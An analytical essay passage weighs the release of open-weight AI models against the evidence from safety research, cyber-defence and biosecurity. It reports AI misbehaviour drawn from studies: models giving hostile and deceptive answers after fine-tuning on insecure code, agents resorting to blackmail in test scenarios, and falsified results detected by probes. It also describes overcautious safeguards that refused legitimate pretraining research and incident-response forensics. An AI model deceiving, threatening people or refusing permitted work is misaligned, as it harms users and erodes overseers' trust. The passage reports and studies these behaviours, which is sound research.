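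Some rewordings of the questions pushed the models' answers below chance, but probes on the activations still scored above 0.98. Steering changed behaviour on three tasks, while random changes to the activations did not. A tester who sees only the answers could therefore conclude that a model can't recognise a test, even though its activations carry that information. The team focused its probing and steering on very small models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters. Earlier research had also found that such probes can pick up a prompt's format instead of its purpose, so the 0.98 may overstate how well they work.

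The second finding concerns how training shapes behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave hostile and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested how general this is by fine-tuning 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure code and, separately, on insecure code, with two runs of each. Every model then completed 240 sentences, one of which began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. Another AI model graded the completions from 0 to 10.

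Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, had insecure copies that did significantly worse than the secure ones in both runs. Three more showed the effect in one run. Because Schreiber and Goldstein had saved checkpoints every five steps, they could see when the misalignment began. Models usually learned the coding task first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. They couldn't try this on GPT-4o because OpenAI's service did not provide the necessary checkpoints. Instead, they made each training step smaller, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. But when they fine-tuned the open models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and no stopping point prevented this while keeping 90% of the skill.

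In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They suspected that models learn to act like dangerous AI from text about it. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that differed only in the AI-related content of their training text. They then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

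| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Ordinary web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the text. On scenarios for which the team had written no documents, the model trained on examples of good behaviour still made misaligned choices only 6% of the time, compared with 40% for the ordinary model. After all the models had the same further training as assistants, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the figures were 9% and 34%. But choosing between two written options is an easy test, and a model that passes it might still act badly when it has real tools. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also notes that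 all four kinds of pretraining, including the one with good examples, left models open to emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning.

The pretraining study also shows how much some safety research depends on resources other than weights. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, or about $40,000 at $2 an hour. The team also relied on open training text and a published recipe for the later training, but it did not need the weights of any frontier model.

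### What outsiders contribute

Researchers outside the frontier laboratories produce most of the published work on AI safety. A 2026 analysis collected 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 and identified affiliations for 465 of them. Only 36% had an author at a frontier laboratory. That share rose to 52% among the most cited quarter, which still leaves nearly half to outside researchers. At three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had authors on only about a tenth of the roughly 2,300 safety papers. Both counts exclude the laboratories' unpublished work, and the conference count also excludes work they publish only on their own websites.

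Later work on emergent misalignment is better evidence of the value of access to weights than a count of papers. The original study relied on eight questions that its authors had picked because they showed interesting behaviour. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites another study of open models in which the rate stayed well under 1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples cured a misaligned model almost at once, then traced most of the apparent cure to differences in answer length. To look for the mechanism, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares separately fine-tuned models and reports that three of the five components most involved in the misalignment were in the same places in every model.

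Within about a year, this work replaced an alarming claim about a commercial model with a more modest and more useful one about when the problem occurs and how to avoid it. A developer's own staff could have done the same work, but they have less reason to publish a flaw in their employer's product and little reason to spend months studying a competitor's.

### What closed developers offer instead

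Closed developers give outside researchers some help. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (July 2025) listed free API credit from Anthropic, typically worth $1,000, and a public fine-tuning API from OpenAI. It also recorded one outsider, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, as having the access of an Anthropic employee.

OpenAI has since begun to close its self-service fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it lost the option in May 2026, and nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job after 6 January 2027. After that, outsiders will need a special arrangement to repeat the original emergent-misalignment experiment on GPT-4o, while anyone with enough hardware can still repeat it on DeepSeek-V3.1.

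Safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate research. In comments on *Model access for third parties*, a 2026 post about the gap between what insiders and outsiders can use, one researcher reported that Anthropic's Fable refused to help with anything involving pretraining, even of toy models. Another said that safeguards against hacking had become a serious obstacle to research on controlling untrustworthy AI. A third, however, had no trouble using Fable for interpretability work on small models. Professional evaluators sometimes get models with fewer restrictions. According to the same discussion, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, use GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails, but Apollo Research, another evaluator, had no version of Fable without its strict limits on AI research.

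The third premise is therefore true in late 2026, since no closed developer offers the public anything close to what weights provide. It is less certain to remain true. Miller and colleagues point out that wider access exposes trade secrets, which gives companies a lasting reason to keep it narrow. Regulation is pushing toward wider access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for giving evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, though this covers formal evaluations and not academic research in general. One contributor to the discussion of model access also expects companies to build more secure fine-tuning tools so that they can rely less on trusting their own employees, and such tools would be easier to share. In interviews for GovAI's *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, researchers said that the access they need varies greatly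 by field, so structured access (deep access for chosen outsiders, without publication) could replace weights for some of them sooner than for others.

### Whether the findings carry over

Some results from small open models have reappeared in large closed ones. Three months after Tice and colleagues released the February version of their paper, Anthropic reported that Claude models became better aligned after training on documents about the company's principles for Claude and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, even though these texts looked nothing like the tests. The two teams used different methods, so Anthropic's result is not a replication, but both found an effect in the same direction. This suggests that researchers can learn something about a much larger model by studying one with 6.9 billion parameters.

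Researchers can also use an open model to inspect a closed one's output. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Google's closed Gemini model at work through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used probes on GLM's activations to look for falsified results. The probes ranked the transcripts very well, with an AUROC of 0.979, but with a threshold set to flag no more than 2% of innocent turns, they caught only 57% of the falsifying transcripts. At 1%, they caught 19%. The method reads GLM's activations, not Gemini's, so it can't detect anything that left no trace in the transcript.

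Schreiber and Goldstein, however, found emergent misalignment from insecure code consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Across their models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and severity was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. Someone who had tested only models that fit on a single accelerator would have concluded that insecure code did little harm, which is wrong for the large models that many people use. Testing only small models can therefore miss a danger entirely, which is worse for safety research than measuring it imprecisely.

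Hardware is often a bigger obstacle to safety research than secrecy. The best open models trail closed ones by only months, so studying them should teach researchers a good deal about closed frontier models. But few universities can run the best open models, let alone train variants. Most of the models in the CSET sample had 7 to 70 billion parameters. A researcher with one or two accelerators will keep studying small models whether or not anyone releases a larger one.

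Research on the faults of open models also has value even if none of it applies to closed models, because so many people use open models. But part of that value exists only because developers released the models. If a release creates a danger and research then removes half of it, the research has reduced *H*, the harm from the release, and should not also count as part of *B*.

### How often safety research needs a frontier model

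The 2026 analysis that counted affiliations also estimated how much each contribution depended on the most capable models of its time. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the papers and posts and scored 477 of them from 1 to 4. A proof that involves no AI model scores 1, and an experiment that needed only older or smaller models scores 2. A score of 3 means that stronger models improved the work but the main result also appeared without them, and a score of 4 means that the work could not have reached its main result without a frontier model. One study of AI agents that resorted to blackmail in test scenarios scored 3 because, although it included the best closed models, the open DeepSeek-R1 also blackmailed people, in 79% of the main trials.

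| Score | All scored work | Most cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2: no frontier model needed | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3: stronger models helped | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4: frontier model necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% |

The frontier-dependent share fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, or about five of that year's 268 contributions. The underlying scores are rough. In a check of ten papers, the analyst's own scores matched the AI model's on five and differed by one level on the rest. But none of the disagreements involved a score of 4, and in a sample of 100 papers, the share scoring 4 stayed between 0% and 5% under stricter and looser instructions.

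The CSET study examined whether research needs weights, while this analysis measured whether it needs frontier models. Interpretability research depends heavily on weights but little on frontier models, with 86.5% of it scoring 1 or 2. Research on controlling and monitoring AI had the highest frontier-dependent share, at 8.9%, but much of that work concerns behaviour, which researchers can often study through an API. Many researchers already divide their work this way. Among the 330 contributions with usable information about the models involved, 64% used both open and closed models, 26% only open ones, and 10% only closed ones.

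The value of a release to safety research therefore depends on what is already open. Let *R*(*q*) be the value of the research that outsiders can do when the best open model has quality *q*. Publishing a model of quality *q*₁ when the best open model has quality *q*₀ adds *R*(*q*₁) − *R*(*q*₀). If nearly all the work can be done on models somewhat behind the frontier, *R* rises steeply at first and then flattens, as we would expect of a best-shot good once the best shot is good enough for most purposes. In that case, safety research is a strong reason to have capable open models but a much weaker reason to publish the most capable model as soon as it exists.

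This conclusion is limited for three reasons. First, outsiders who can't examine a frontier model's internals won't write papers that require it, so a share of 1.9% could reflect exclusion as well as lack of need. Second, the most cited work relies more on strong models, so the contributions that would suffer without them may be worth more than average. Third, models keep improving. A model that trailed the frontier in 2025 was still far better than most models of 2023, and the large open models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment did not exist in 2023. The evidence is compatible with releasing each generation some months late, but it does not support freezing open models at today's level.

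### Misuse and faster capabilities research

Anyone can use the open weights that help safety researchers, and most of those who do are not working on safety. Many papers in the CSET sample, for example, made models more capable or cheaper to run. One 2022 paper used GPT-2 to demonstrate a faster way of handling long texts. It has more than 2,000 citations, and at least seven other papers in the sample used its method. Even after years of rapid growth, safety papers made up only about 8% of those accepted at two of the leading machine-learning conferences in 2026. If open weights speed up all research equally, more capable models will arrive sooner, along with the means of making them safe.

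People already misuse open models. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned to remove safeguards. He also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which has observed that offenders prefer open models for making sexual images of children because nobody can moderate what happens on a private device.

Defenders of open weights can answer that the leading developers already have full access to their own models and will do capabilities research anyway. Outside safety researchers have no comparable access without open weights, so openness may speed up their work proportionally more than it speeds up capabilities research. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the leading developers can adopt every efficiency trick that outsiders publish.

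Research on open models produces protections for open models. Casper, who works on such protections at MIT, reports that removing hazardous biology from the training data made a model roughly ten times as resistant to harmful fine-tuning as earlier methods had. Safeguards that developers add after training usually withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile training, and a couple of hundred at best. Casper considers the dangers of open models very large and their research benefits hard to overstate.

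The strength of each reply depends on the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows that some models might enable acute misuse if developers published them, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might seriously hold back science or concentrate power. Publishing a model well behind the best open one adds little to what attackers already have and may still help researchers who need a particular size or design. The balance is less favourable for a new model that leads the field. Kimi K3 was clearly more useful to an attacker than GLM-5.2, but a researcher who wanted to fit probes or compare training runs could probably have done most of the same work on GLM-5.2.

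## Access for defenders, and whom withholding delays

GLM-5.2 was also good enough for defenders at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026. They had found an intruder in the company's systems and had to work out what it had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models on commercial services. The job required them to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests as they would have blocked an attacker's. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

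A week later, the open letter of 24 July argued in general terms that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. If so, better defence is part of *B*, the good that a release does for everyone else, and withholding a model for safety reasons can make people less safe.

### What one incident can show

The incident is good evidence that a closed service can fail a legitimate defender during an emergency. It also suggests that the replacement need not be a frontier model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so the responders managed with a model about seven months behind. Running it themselves also kept the company credentials referred to in the log on the company's own systems, which a more permissive commercial service would not have done.

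Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, drew a broader conclusion. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to give them to everyone. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, used the incident to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely. Hugging Face's own disclosure was more careful, stating that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

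The evidence from one incident is limited. Nobody ran the same log through several models under matched conditions, so it is unknown how much of the success was due to GLM-5.2. It is also unclear how often commercial services refuse such work, or how long a responder would have to wait for an exception. Hugging Face has hardware and expertise that most victims of an attack lack. OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its own models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards, so the incident is no evidence of how much open models help attackers.

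The responders needed a model they could run themselves, but it didn't have to be one that anyone could download. A developer could give vetted responders a private copy, or lift some safeguards for them on its own service. Anthropic had already started a programme that lifted some safeguards by May, and OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme after the incident, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Rob Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, objects to such arrangements. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," he wrote for SANS, a security training organisation. He has a point, because a victim in the middle of an attack can't wait for approval, and providers can approve in advance only the organisations that think to apply, whereas open weights are also available to those that don't.

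### How withholding can favour attackers

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the defenders' argument mathematically. An attacker who can't download a model may still be able to get a comparable capability by stealing the model, training another on its outputs, buying access through an intermediary, or using a similar model from abroad. A small hospital or a volunteer software project has fewer such substitutes. If attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, withholding the model delays defenders more than attackers.

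The model has two groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and defenders. While the developer withholds its weights, each group searches for a substitute. A group's chance of finding one in the next month does not depend on how long it has already searched, so the waiting time is exponential, with a rate λ and an average of 1/λ years. Commey's baseline sets λS = 0.95 for adversaries and λD = 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. At these rates, adversaries find a substitute before defenders do 58% of the time.

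The next step is to add up how long each group has the capability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate ρ, access at time *t* has a weight of e^(−ρ*t*). A group that has to find its own substitute then has an expected discounted access of

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

Commey sets ρ at 0.35, which gives 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30) ≈ 2.09 for adversaries and 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05) ≈ 1.90 for defenders. Since A always rises with λ, withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD.

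Withholding leaves both adversaries and defenders worse off in absolute terms. Each group would have 1/ρ ≈ 2.86 if the developer published the model immediately, so adversaries lose 0.77 and defenders 0.95 under withholding. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what each group would have done with the lost access.

A government may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. The probability that a group has found a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), and a release adds something only if the group hasn't found one. If the model's usefulness to the group is *q*, the release adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*) on average. The table gives the results after one year for a model that is equally useful to everyone (*q* = 1).

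| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | What a release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | about 0% | almost 1 |

The first two rows alone make release look attractive, because it adds more to defenders than to their most capable opponents. But this comparison assumes that the model is equally useful to both groups. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, and a release adds 0.68 to adversaries and 0.61 to defenders.

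### Attackers who have no other route

Opportunists are people who would misuse a powerful model if it were easy to get but who can't steal one, train one or buy access to one. Withholding works best against them, so a release gives them nearly all of the capability. Including their row in the table can reverse the overall conclusion.

To see how, let φ be the good or harm that a group does with each unit of added capability, which depends on the group's size as well as its skill. Ignoring permanent losses, a release does more good than harm after a year if

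0.50 φD > 0.39 φS + 1.00 φO.

Suppose defenders prevent as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries cause, so φD = φS = 1. Opportunists then cancel the defenders' whole advantage if they cause about 11% as much harm per unit as the sophisticated adversaries (φO ≈ 0.11).

However, "almost 1" assumes that opportunists find no substitute all year, which a closed American developer can't rely on while others keep publishing. If a comparable open model arrives after six months on average, in line with the lag that AISI measured on cyber tasks, every group finds substitutes at a rate of at least 2 per year. Publishing the closed model then adds at most e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 to opportunists' probability of access after a year. An open rival also reaches all three groups on the same day, whereas Commey treats their searches as independent. The more that substitutes come from public releases, the less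 withholding favours either adversaries or defenders. If every capable developer withheld its weights, there would be no such releases, and the opportunists' figure would return to almost 1.

Commey also works out how fast adversaries must be for a broad release to do better than controlled access. In a simple version, where harm rises in proportion to capability, this threshold depends on θ. To find θ, suppose that adversaries could never get a substitute. Take the lead that control would then have over release, and divide it by the harm adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. When θ lies between 0 and 1, the threshold is

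λS* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

With ρ = 0.35 and θ = 0.5, release is better if adversaries need less than 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. With θ = 0.75, that threshold falls to about 11 months. If opportunists or permanent losses matter enough to push θ above 1, release is worse however quickly adversaries find a substitute. If the other benefits of release are large enough to make θ negative, release is better even against adversaries who never find one.

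### Four ways to release a model

The full version of the model compares four policies.

- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- **A defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and the developer later publishes the weights with safeguards.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes at once, with default safeguards.
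- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes at once, with almost no safeguards.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the default safeguards. The safeguards can still be worthwhile, because in the baseline they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse while making defenders 13% less effective. Open weights also reach more defenders, who protect more kinds of software in more places. However, the baseline subtracts a one-off welfare penalty for each open release because nobody can recall it. Welfare is in arbitrary units, so only the differences matter.

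| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of 2,048 parameter points where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The defender-first window comes out best at baseline, by a narrow margin. Its best length is 1.72 years, but Commey allowed no window longer than two years and warns against treating the figure as a recommendation. The last column shows how often each policy came out best when Commey varied 13 inputs at once. Safeguarded open weights did so most often, at 43.6%, but that share depends on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs and is not the probability that the policy is right.

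Controlled access is best at 7.7% of the points when those ranges are narrow and at 32.3% when they are wide, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The share for controlled access depends more on opportunistic misuse and the assumed benefits of openness than on the speed of adversaries, from which the paper starts. It falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for adversary speed to 12.9% in the fastest. It rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest, and falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness grow.

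The model assumes the size of the benefits, which is one of the main things in dispute. Commey varies how much more benefit the open policies bring than controlled access, but keeps the ranking fixed, with minimally restricted weights always bringing the most. The other inputs are illustrative too. Nobody has measured how long adversaries or defenders take to find an adequate substitute, how much harm newly equipped opportunists would do, or how often a defender with an AI model turns it into working protection. The shares therefore don't establish which policy a government should choose, but the model does show what the government would need to find out.

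### When both sides get the same model

In Commey's analysis, defenders gain protection as access spreads. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) takes a closer look at the work that protection requires and reaches a conclusion less favorable to open weights.

Their model is a race between an attacker and a defender over software flaws. Each takes one action per round, which represents a week. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit for it, and can then attack in every remaining round. The defender has to find the same flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install the patch everywhere. Shipping a patch can also reveal the flaw to an attacker who hasn't found it, because the attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software.

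Each step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model in use, except shipping, which always succeeds. Landolt and colleagues couldn't observe these probabilities, so they had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the values from benchmark results. If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic introduced in April 2026, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks to get a working exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks to ship a patch. The same calculation for two older models shows how the race changed.

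| Model that both sides use | Weeks to a working exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare rose only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. Patches and exploits both arrived sooner, but users still took nine weeks to install the patches.

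Landolt and colleagues attribute the increase in attacks to the defender's work having more steps than the attacker's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the defender had just as many steps with GPT-4o and still shipped the patch first on average. The simulated experts estimated that the chance of writing an exploit in a given week rose more than sixfold between the two models, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rose a little more than threefold. Part of the increase in attacks may therefore come from their estimate that AI progress has favoured attackers, which real measurements might not confirm.

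Giving the newest model to the defender first produced a much better result. With the defender on Mythos Preview and the attacker still on Opus 4.6, welfare improved to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26. The developer in the game also loses something for every week it delays the public release. With that loss included, its best choice was a defender-first window of 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Withholding the model from both sides gave the defender no such advantage, because both stayed on the older model. When the team varied the estimated probabilities, a defender-first window remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models compared.

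### Why the two models disagree

The baseline results of both models favour a period of early access for defenders. Their results differ on what happens when everyone gets an AI model at once, mostly because their assumptions differ.

| Question | Commey | Landolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can attackers get the capability without a release? | Sophisticated ones can, after about a year on average | No, they stay one generation behind |
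| Does wider access mean more defence? | Yes, more defenders protect more software | No, a single defender stands for all of them |
| What must defenders do with access? | Immediate use at baseline, with delays in a separate test | Find, patch, test, ship and wait for users |
| Do other benefits of openness count? | Yes, and open policies have more of them | No |

Landolt and colleagues model a single defender who is never excluded, so they can't show that withholding harms excluded defenders. The attacker in their game has no other source of the capability, so they also can't show that a defender-first window fails when attackers get it elsewhere. Commey assumes that defenders can use a published model immediately, which favors broad release. When he adds delays, immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first window only if defenders put the published model to effective use sooner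 than sophisticated adversaries do.

Commey's formula for a successful window helps to bring the two together. A window works if the selected defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is

P = μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

Commey's baseline assumes that defenders take just under five months on average to deploy (μ = 2.5), and the 168-day window then succeeds 58% of the time. If adversaries instead find a substitute after six months on average, which is within the range of AISI's measured lag, success falls to 49%. If defenders also need a year on average to deploy, it falls to 25%, and even an endless window would succeed only a third of the time.

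So the better policy depends on whether defenders can turn access into protection faster than attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed systems. Four to seven months would be about as long as the window that Landolt and colleagues recommend. Whether that is long enough depends on how defenders use it, and there is some evidence about this for 2026.

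### A defender-first window in practice

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. A well-staffed organisation that repairs its own software can evidently gain a lot from early access.

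The results for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, were less encouraging. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. The company expected many more patches within its usual 90-day disclosure period. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up with the reports.

By November the backlog was much larger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported a calculation by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck that only 217 of 37,966 findings were marked as fixed. That comparison makes the fix rate look too low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checked it against Anthropic's own dashboard, which listed 629 flaws with published patches. Maintainers had received reports of only 5,087 of the findings, and the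 dashboard does not count what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed privately in their own products. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to be critical.

Even on the more generous count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the unpatched reports did not describe real flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports, examined 34, and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Landolt and colleagues gave their defender two flaws to deal with in their main example and never more than three.

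Anthropic's figures date from 2 November. Two days later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, in AISI's network tests. The head start had lasted about seven months, longer than the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues calculated. When it ended, most of the reported open-source flaws still had no patch.

This is also a problem for advocates of open weights. If the shortage is of people to check and repair flaws, giving everyone the model will send more reports to the same overworked maintainers. In a pilot with six open-source projects, GitHub and Microsoft instead reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports before sending anything to the maintainers (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

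Wide access helps more when it reaches people who can make the repairs themselves. Business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks after Anthropic offered them a security tool. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code. This supports Commey's assumption that more participants can mean more protection. But the companies used a closed model through a service, so the result doesn't show that the weights had to be public. Open weights add most for defenders whom such services exclude or refuse, or who can't trust them, as in the Hugging Face case.

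### When defence takes years

Software defenders can send a finished patch to millions of machines at almost no cost. Biology has no equivalent, so Amodei fears that capable models could help attackers more there. He points out in Anthropic's statement that an attacker might need only widely available materials to make a pandemic virus, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

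In Commey's terms, a release immediately gives defenders more capability, but little of it becomes protection for years. Attackers need no comparable rollout. The value of almost 1 for opportunists therefore matters much more than the 0.50 for defenders, because one success by a person with no other route could kill people all over the world. This risk lasts for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the weights.

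A defender-first window is also less likely to work when defenders are slow to deploy protection. If they need three years on average and adversaries find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, a one-year window works about 19% of the time, compared with 70% under the faster deployment he assumes at baseline. Even a window that never closed would work only 26% of the time. Longer restraint becomes useful if substitutes are rare. If adversaries needed ten years on average to find one, a five-year window would work 68% of the time. Keeping substitutes that rare would require restraint by nearly every capable developer worldwide.

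Supporters of open weights can answer that slow defence is a reason to start early. If a state already has a comparable model, withholding another one does not make that state less dangerous, but it may deprive vaccine researchers of a useful tool. Commey works out when a safeguarded release is better in such a case:

Δb + ΔhD − Δm > ρΔI.

Here Δb is the yearly gain in general benefits, ΔhD is the yearly harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, Δm is the yearly harm from additional opportunistic misuse, and ΔI is the additional expected one-off loss from the release being permanent. Suppose the two benefits total 0.5 and the harm from misuse is 0.2. With ρ = 0.35, release is better as long as ΔI is below (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.35 ≈ 0.86.

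The reply is sound for an adversary that really has a substitute, and it is a good argument for giving biologists access, but it is a weaker argument for publication. A state's secret model does not help a lone attacker, whom a public release would equip for the first time, so Δm and ΔI could both be large. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories are also far fewer and easier to identify than the people who maintain the world's software, so a model developer could reach many of them, though not all, through structured access. Reaching defenders whom nobody thought to select is very important in cybersecurity, but the benefit is therefore probably smaller in biology, and the possible loss is greater.

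A better reply, which doesn't require anyone to accept that loss, is that developers may be able to publish models that are of little use for biological attacks but still useful for other work. Casper reported that removing hazardous biology from the training data made one open model harder to adapt for such attacks, and Anthropic mentions research with AE Studio on modular training as another promising way to make open weights safer. If a model passed the tests that Amodei wants, even after determined attempts to restore the missing knowledge, his biological objection to publishing it would mostly no longer apply. Removing hazardous knowledge would hurt defenders more in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to fix it takes largely the same skill as finding it to attack it.

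## Decentralisation and resistance to concentrated power

An open-weight model without hazardous knowledge of biology could still weaken a few companies' control of AI, and many supporters of open weights value them mainly for this reason. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that if the future comes to depend on AI, open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". In 2024 Chatham House, a British think tank, published a call to make decentralising AI power a policy goal in itself, comparable to antitrust enforcement.

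People who argue this way are making up to three separate claims:

- Open weights increase competition in the market for AI.
- They free users and states from dependence on a provider who can refuse them, watch them or cut them off.
- They make it harder for a small group to seize political power with the help of AI.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Ten companies might compete fiercely to supply AI to a president who is using it to get rid of the courts. A hospital that runs its own model depends less on its old provider, but this does not help stop such a president.

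### Competition and the 88% figure

The competition argument starts from the observation that a few companies sell most of the AI that businesses buy. Publishing a model lets companies that could never have trained it host it and sell access, which should give buyers lower prices and better terms.

In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan writes that three providers account for roughly 88% of American enterprises' use of AI through APIs, which gives them substantial power over prices and terms. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an American company that develops open-weight models and signed the open letter of July 2026.

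His figure comes from *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), for which the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies. Respondents estimated how their companies divided their work among models, and the team weighted the answers by company scale to approximate spending. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo discloses that it has invested in Anthropic. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey by another investor, a16z, puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. The surveys differ on which company leads, but both show closed developers taking most of the money.

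Spending is a poor measure of how much people use open models. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines pays no API bill, so the 88% figure mostly leaves out this use. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, open models account for a third of use but four percent of spending. If so, spending understates their share of use about eightfold.

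Publishing weights doesn't guarantee that large companies will use them. Tully and colleagues found that open models' share of the enterprise market fell from 19% to 11% in a year, partly because Meta had released no major Llama model since April 2025. Chinese open models had only 1% of the market. Start-ups and independent developers were much keener on them, which fits the shift towards open models on OpenRouter.

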